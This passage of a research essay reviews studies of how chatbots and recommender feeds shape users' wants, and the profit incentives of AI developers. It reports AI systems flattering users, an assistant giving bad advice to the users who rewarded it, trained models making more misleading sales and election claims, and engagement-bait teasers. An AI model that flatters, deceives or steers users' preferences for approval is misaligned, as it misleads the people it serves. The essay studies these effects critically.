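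The topics may partly explain why the results differ. Everyone in the American study brought personal problems, whereas half of the British participants debated policy with a chatbot that always argued one side. Kirk and colleagues asked their questions once a week, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every conversation. Kirk and colleagues also combined feeling understood with feeling connected and believing the AI was aware of one's thoughts, which may be harder to sustain as the novelty wears off. The American study used a different model and had fewer sessions.

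Memory probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results. The American chatbot forgot everything between conversations, and giving the British one a memory made little difference to most results. Testing both chatbots with the same topics and questions would show whether the conflict is real. For now, neither study is good evidence that people generally come to feel more or less understood by AI over time.

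### Longer use and heavier use

In another month-long trial, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

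These assignments made little difference. After adjusting for time spent, the voice groups scored at most about a tenth of a point lower than the text group on loneliness (a four-point scale) and emotional dependence (a five-point scale). Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because the voices led people to talk for longer. People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But a bad month might lead someone both to talk more and to become lonelier.

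Unlike the British participants, these people could talk for longer than the researchers required. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the average hardly changed over the four weeks. If using ChatGPT for a month made most people want it more, we would expect some increase in use. A few people used it much more, up to an average of 28 minutes a day, and the overall average might not show whether a small group came to want it more.

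The trial had no group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included one in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Some of their 183 participants played word games, while the others talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, they found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, though with so few participants they could easily have missed a small one.

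Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used social chatbots more, they tended to report more emotional isolation later. When they felt less connected to others, they tended to use chatbots more later. The two patterns could form a loop in which a lonely person turns to a chatbot, becomes lonelier and turns to it again. The person would seek the chatbot more as it served them less, with no change in how much they liked it.

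However, the evidence for the two directions of the loop comes from different measures. The link from chatbot use to loneliness appeared on a single question about isolation but not on a broader measure of social connection, while the link from loneliness to chatbot use appeared on the broader measure. Folk and Dunn also observed people's chatbot use rather than assigning it, so a bereavement or a move to a new city could have caused both the loneliness and the use. They call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

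### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Repeated attempts at persuasion by a chatbot don't always change people's views much. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

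Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects are equivalent to shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the covert arguments grew over time.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions to create openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who did receive the arguments. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as people whose conversations had offered the fewest,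 but they were no more persuaded.

This result is only indirect evidence about wants, because it concerns opinions about a government payment rather than a desire to use a product. A chatbot can be warm or flattering in every reply, but it can bring up basic income only when somebody mentions money or work. The British participants experienced warmth in each of their 20 conversations. That may be why a month of it changed their intentions, while eight weeks of occasional arguments hardly changed anyone's politics.

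A smaller test in the same project measured something closer to what people want. In the third week, before the main experiment started, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot presented social media favourably to some participants and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version improved attitudes to social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. A conversation can evidently improve people's attitudes to a product for some time, at least when the conversation is about that product.

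People also noticed the covert arguments. They rated the chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 standard deviations), but they sent about as many messages as everyone else. They may have continued for the money, since participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week. Even so, the mismatch between what they said and what they did is a reason for caution about the British trial, where the best evidence for a preference shift is also what people said they would do.

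### How a feed could gain by changing tastes

A recommender system can learn to change people's tastes even if nobody tells it to. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because a platform may have more content for them or because they may be stronger and so lead to more clicks. A system that plans ahead can therefore gain by moving users towards those tastes.

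Suppose a user clicks on half of the documentaries a feed shows. At first the user clicks on only 30% of angry political posts, but each one seen raises that rate by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. A system that maximizes the chance of the next click will show a documentary. Over ten items, documentaries would get 5 clicks on average and angry posts 6.9, so a system that maximizes total clicks over ten items will show the posts and change the user's taste. The two choices tie over five items, and over more than five, the posts get more clicks.

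The user also becomes easier to predict, since a system can predict the clicks of someone who clicks 90% of the time more accurately than those of someone who clicks half the time. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the point that a prediction system does better if its users become more predictable.

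This complicates Agarwal and colleagues' case for rewarding return visits. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) observes that large platforms were considering long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait. Training a system on what users do over months reduces its incentive to trick them in the short term but increases its incentive to change what they will want later. Such changes may also be harder to detect, because each recommendation can look harmless.

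Carroll and colleagues suggest testing a system for this before release, by training a second model on past behaviour to predict how users' tastes would develop. They then compare those tastes with the ones the same users would have developed under a feed that picked items at random, and add up

value of each chosen item under the new tastes − its value under the tastes the user would otherwise have had

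In the example above, suppose the user would have clicked on 30% of angry posts after using a random feed. Once the user clicks on 90%, each post adds 0.6 to the total. A high total is only a warning, because a feed that led somebody to love free jazz would also produce a high total.

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a planning system pushed almost everyone's tastes to the same place and scored 35% worse on this measure than a system that optimized only for the next click. The next-click system also shifted tastes, though less. The simulated users' tastes changed by a rule the researchers chose, so the result shows what such systems would do if people behaved that way. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind happened in practice.

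### Lasting changes on real platforms

The experiments on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues come closer to measuring whether repeated use changes what people want. The researchers randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching people to the algorithmic feed moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching people away from it did not produce a comparable shift back. Users had followed conservative activists while on the algorithmic feed, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off.

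That is a lasting change in what people choose to see, but some of it reflects the list of accounts they follow rather than a lasting change in their interests. Someone who follows an activist and loses interest after a week will keep seeing the activist's posts until they unfollow the account.

A recommender can also prolong a change in what people engage with. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, and engagement stayed higher after it ended. The researchers attribute this mainly to the algorithm, which had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and rearranged their feeds. They considered persuasion or novelty a less likely explanation, based on which categories of content the feeds later favoured and which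 users changed most.

Researchers who remove a treatment and look for a lasting change can therefore mistake a change in the feed for a change in the user. The fall in phone use that outlasted the payments in Allcott and colleagues' study might be partly due to the feeds, which kept adapting during the three weeks in which people were cutting down. To tell the two apart, a platform would have to reset its personalization for some users when the treatment ended. Trials of chatbots mostly avoid this problem. The model in the American study kept no memory between conversations, so any lasting effect had to come from a change in the people.

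Beyond these experiments, the evidence on feeds is divided. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites several randomised trials in which feeds entrenched people's views and other studies that found the opposite, with one paper cited on both sides. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that the effects of news feeds depend on users' existing leanings and on how the feed works, and that studies of real users are usually short. Most of this research also concerns political opinions, and a feed could leave those unchanged while still getting people into the habit of checking their phones whenever they have to wait.

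### When users and models change each other

If wants do change with use, the next version of a model will learn from people whom the last version influenced. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe this loop with two equations. A generator produces several candidates, users pick the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the next version on those picks, sometimes mixed with a fixed set of outside data. If p(x) is the share of the generator's output that consists of item x, then

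next p(x) = (1 − η) × share of x in the outside data + η × p(x) × H(x)

Here η is the fraction of training data that comes from users' picks. H(x) is the rate at which users pick x divided by the rate at which the generator produces it, so it is above 1 for items users favour. If users choose among many candidates, H(x) is exp(τ × r(x)) divided by its average over everything the generator produces. The number r(x) measures how well x fits users' current tastes, and τ measures how consistently they choose what fits.

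Users' tastes, w, then move towards whatever the new version produces:

next w = (1 − β) × w + β × average features of the new output

A β of 0 means tastes never change, and a β of 1 means users immediately come to want whatever they are shown.

Suppose an assistant gives frank and flattering answers equally often, and users' tastes are 0.6 for flattery and 0.4 for frankness. Set τ = 1 and β = 0.1, with no outside data. After one round, 55% of answers are flattering. After ten rounds, 93% are flattering, and users' taste for flattery has risen to 0.72. If their tastes had stayed at 0.6, the share after ten rounds would still have been 88%. Most of the change in the assistant would therefore happen without any shift in preferences. The shift speeds up the change slightly and would make users harder to win back with frank answers.

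Wei and colleagues prove that without outside data, if the generator's output and users' tastes both start close enough to any one item, that item's share of the output approaches 100% and tastes come to match it. With enough outside data, the system reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. In the example, if half of each round's training data came from a set split evenly between frank and flattering answers, both the answers and the tastes would slowly return to an even split.

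The proof requires far more outside data than a developer would want to use. Even if users chose almost at random, it would guarantee a single equilibrium only when more than five-sixths of the data came from outside. At τ = 5, the value used in the researchers' experiments, users' picks could make up no more than about one part in ten billion of the data. These are worst-case figures, and Wei and colleagues found that much less outside data was enough in their experiments. They retrained an image generator for 20 rounds with simulated users who started out preferring aeroplanes. Without outside data, aeroplanes grew from about 10% of the images to over 95%. When the users started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the data was real photographs, all ten categories stayed close to equal in both cases.

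People don't always come to prefer what they are shown. In the British trial, people with a cold chatbot came to find it more engaging, as the second equation predicts, but people with a warm one came to find it slightly less engaging. Many people also get bored. The equations also leave out satisfaction, so they can't show whether the loop separates what people pursue from what satisfies them.

Qiu and colleagues model a similar loop in beliefs, which could open one. In their model, an AI learns what its users think and reports the combined view back to them. The users take it as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. If there are N − 1 users, each user gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂ and the AI gives each user's view a weight of λ₁, the group settles on a false belief whenever

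(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough. If a group wrongly came to believe that agreement is good for friendships, its members could keep seeking agreement from an assistant while their friendships suffered. The model leaves out checks from outside the loop, such as a friend who objects, which would weaken the effect. In a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after some new versions came out, though in some cases it rose over time.

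Users can also separate into groups without anyone's tastes changing. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers then trained identical copies of three small models on simulated feedback, with 90% of each copy's feedback coming from one party's supporters. The copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. In a further test with a smaller model, the copies disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 4% when both learned from everyone.

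## How a trained model differs from a profit-seeking firm

Critics of advertising accused firms that profited from shaping people's wants, but in the simulations where models and users changed each other, nobody earned anything from the result. Galbraith thought producers created the wants they satisfied and Hayek doubted that they could, but both assumed that the producer was trying to sell something, which may not be true of a trained model.

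| | Firm | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| What decides which ones survive | Sales and investors | Scores in training, then the developer's tests |
| Aim while operating | Revenue | Possibly none |
| Period that counts | Months or years | Often a single answer or conversation |
| Gain from a customer's return | Money | Nothing |
| Who can correct it | Managers, customers, competitors and courts | The developer |

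### Habits without an aim

A soap company that tries a new jingle watches its sales and drops the jingle if they don't rise. Training on approval instead leaves a model with habits that earned high scores during training, and the developer usually stops changing the model's internal numbers before release. When the woman with the business plan reads that her idea is brilliant, the praise may therefore be a habit rather than an attempt to get a thumbs-up. Similarly, people's taste for sugar probably evolved because it helped their ancestors survive, but people don't eat sweet food in order to have more descendants.

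The goodbyes in Han and colleagues' experiment look like a habit of this sort, since saying "bye" to people who have only just said hello is unlikely to earn hearts. The assistant that Williams and colleagues trained is harder to classify, because it gave bad advice only to the few users who rewarded it. That could be an elaborate habit or something closer to an aim. A researcher could test this by convincing a model that nobody was collecting ratings any more. If it then flattered people less, it had probably been seeking ratings. If it flattered them as much as before, the flattery was probably a habit.

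The distinction may not matter to the user. The shortfall in the woman's budget is the same whether or not anybody profits from her overlooking it. The lack of a motive could even make things worse. A firm that sees customers leaving can change course, but a trained model keeps flattering users until somebody retrains it. People also discount what a salesman tells them because they know he wants the sale. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was more objective, so an assistant with nothing to gain might be more persuasive when it is wrong.

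Firms don't always pursue what makes them successful, either. A games studio that stumbles on a habit-forming design may outgrow its rivals even if its founders only wanted to make a good game.

### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to succeed in simulated markets where the models themselves had nothing to earn. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

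For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who commented on both versions and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version most of them chose. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the comments.

The trained models then competed against the originals on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o compared each text with its source to look for false or misleading claims. These are the results for the variant that included comments:

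| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

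The increases are less dramatic than the paper's headline figures. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13, with almost no extra sales. Llama's increase in misleading pitches was smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the original model. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%.

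The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by age, income and other demographic details. The trained models still won more often than the originals, and misleading sales pitches still increased, by 18% on average. Disinformation in the election task didn't change on average.

In one check, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. But they judged descriptions and didn't receive the products, so they had no chance to discover, for example, that a watch case described as silicone was made of something else. El and Zou note that real users can also draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

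The experiment suggests that rewarding market success can make a model somewhat more deceptive even when nothing in the simulation makes a profit. Outside a simulation, though, it will usually be a firm that decides to reward market success.

### What a developer can change

A model's lack of a stake in the outcome can also help users. A tobacco company has a reason to resist pressure to sell fewer cigarettes because it would lose money, whereas an assistant loses nothing when its developer changes the reward. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, collecting ratings after the outcome instead of before was enough to make the chatbot far more honest.

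A developer can also train a model towards a written standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* describes the constitution as a guide to training, with genuine helpfulness among its core principles. But a model may not always follow its standard. After OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec in force in April 2025 said the assistant was there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

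Developers can overrule their users' approval too. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite protests, and Fortune reported that OpenAI's newer model had extra guardrails to discourage the kind of relationships the protesters had formed with GPT-4o. Developers can also restrict what other people train. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

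### How profit returns through the developer

The developer gains when a user comes back, and it decides which signals to train on, which versions to test and which one to release. In this respect, a model is more like an advertising jingle than the soap company that uses it. The jingle has no wish to sell soap, but the company keeps it because it increases sales. An assistant is more powerful than a jingle because it can adapt to each user.

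*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes how this worked with GPT-4o (reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. In internal tests, versions trained heavily this way were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they did unexpectedly well on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

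OpenAI says that after the trouble with GPT-4o it limited the influence of user feedback on training. It soon had commercial reasons to increase that influence again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, with Google catching up, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

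Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances them with expert review and extensive testing. The memo doesn't show how heavily OpenAI then weighted users' choices, so it isn't evidence that later models flattered people more. It does show that OpenAI returned to a signal it knew could mislead, as the weaker version of the profit view predicts. Competition, which Hayek expected to restrain sellers, was part of the pressure to do so.

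### Fees, advertisements and companions

How much a developer gains from heavy use depends on how it charges. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an hour of conversation costs 10 cents to run, and one user talks for 10 hours a month while another talks for 60. A subscription service charges each of them $20 a month. A free service earns 25 cents an hour from advertisements. A companion app charges $10 a month, and its users also buy a $2 extra, such as a voice message from the character, for every five hours they spend on it.

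| Monthly profit | 10 hours | 60 hours | Effect of the extra 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $19.00 | $14.00 | −$5.00 |
| Advertising | $1.50 | $9.00 | +$7.50 |
| Companion app with extras | $13.00 | $28.00 | +$15.00 |

The ideal subscriber is like a gym member who keeps paying but seldom turns up. *Ask Anything*, a commentary on ChatGPT, says heavy users cost more to serve than they pay. But if a light user cancels after six months and a heavy user after nine, the heavy user brings in more in total ($126 compared with $114).

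Advertising revenue roughly covers the cost of serving messages. For example, OpenAI lets free ChatGPT users turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. Business customers often pay by the amount of text a model processes, so the seller earns more when an answer is longer than it needs to be. However, a company can read its bill and compare suppliers more easily than a person can work out whether a friendship with a chatbot is worth the money.

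A companion app's main product is the user's attachment. Replika, an early example, once ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Their distress shows how strongly they wanted the chatbots and how much a seller could charge for access. Some users may have been right that the companions helped, so this isn't evidence that the chatbots served them badly.

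### Pledges and practice in late 2026

Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes. ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026 to users of the free version and of Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. By October, its ad business had expanded to 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

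Advertising still brings in much less than OpenAI's other businesses. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ads were earning at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, though the second figure extrapolates from an unusually busy period. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so even $3 billion a year in ad revenue would be less than $3 per user, compared with $96 a year from a Go subscriber.

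OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers and that the company does "not optimize for time spent". A separate system chooses the ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that infers what a user is looking for over several turns of conversation and runs an auction among advertisers. If the promise holds, the model that writes the answers has no part in earning ad revenue. But a longer conversation might give the ad system more information about what the user wants and more chances to show an ad.

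According to a commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026), OpenAI's pledge on time spent is harder to keep than its promises about the ads themselves. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, offers a cynical reading in which OpenAI would optimise for retention, then for turning free users into paying ones, then for revenue per user. The pledge is also narrow enough to allow all of this.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It adds that less time in the product often means ChatGPT worked. This is reasonable for someone who returns each week with a new spreadsheet problem. But Wadsley and Ihssen's survey suggests that on social media, return visits reflect urges more than time spent does. If the same is true of assistants, OpenAI has kept the more misleading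 of the two measures and given up the other.

Anthropic argues that ads would give it a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude and how often they return, neither of which necessarily shows that Claude is helpful. Its example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and other causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic has therefore kept Claude free of ads, and says it would explain its reasons if it ever revisited the policy.

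But Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and people who stop using a service tend to cancel it. It has also had to answer to new shareholders since it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. Shareholders may press for growth, though it is too early to see any effect on Claude.

None of these statements is evidence of what the companies do. In March 2026, two months after the pledge on time spent, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant because the model kept ending answers with teasers. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update* (2026) lists "you'll never believe" among the phrases that users should now see less often. Users had complained that the teasers were meant to drive engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

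The teasers don't prove that OpenAI was training for longer conversations. A model could pick up the habit from raters who like an offer of further help. But in Han and colleagues' experiment, training on hearts roughly halved the number of follow-up questions, so a simple reward for approval seems an unlikely source. Users and the developer also corrected the fault within weeks, at a time when OpenAI was under pressure to keep its subscribers. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said that the company had missed several monthly sales targets and was struggling with cancellations.

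The best evidence of Anthropic's practice is Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude. Claude had no ads but still agreed too readily with some users, who tended to rate those conversations highly. Avoiding ads evidently doesn't remove the problem, but the study didn't include a version of Claude with ads, so it can't show whether ads would have made the problem worse.

### Comparing business models

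The old complaint about advertisers was that markets reward whatever sells, even if it disappoints people, and that sellers knowingly take advantage of this. The first claim carries over to models, because training can also reward answers that win approval without serving people well. The second applies to developers, if to anyone, because a model may have no aim that corresponds to a seller's wish for profit.

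If so, the business model can affect users only through what the developer does, and a good test would vary the developer's incentives and keep everything else the same. Suppose a developer randomly assigns each of 20 versions of an assistant to 5,000 people for three months. It records how long they talk, how often they return and whether they leave. It then asks everyone, including those who left, whether they are glad of the help. For subscriptions, advertising and selling extras, researchers could work out which version would earn the most and how satisfied its users were.

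If the most profitable version of an AI satisfied people poorly under every business model, the problem would mainly be what companies measure. If the most profitable version under subscriptions satisfied people well but the one under advertising didn't, how the seller earns money would matter a good deal.

The results from Chai, the character app, allow a rough first attempt. Suppose subscription income rises with the number of users who stay, and advertising income with that number multiplied by the length of their conversations. Relative to a chatbot with no scoring model, which counts as 1, the three scoring models would then earn:

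| The scoring model favoured replies after which users would | Subscription income | Advertising income |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on talking | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Not ask for another reply | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Do both | 1.30 | 1.52 |

Both kinds of seller would rank the third scoring model first and disagree only about second place. Advertisers need people to come back as well as to keep talking, so the two business models may lead to more similar products than their incentives for a single conversation suggest. Irvine and colleagues didn't ask users whether they were glad they had spent the time, so we can't tell from their figures whether the more profitable chatbot was also more satisfying.

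Companies also don't always use the version that performs best in their tests. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, although it had done best in tests of whether users returned daily. A full trial should therefore record which version the developer chooses as well as which would earn the most.
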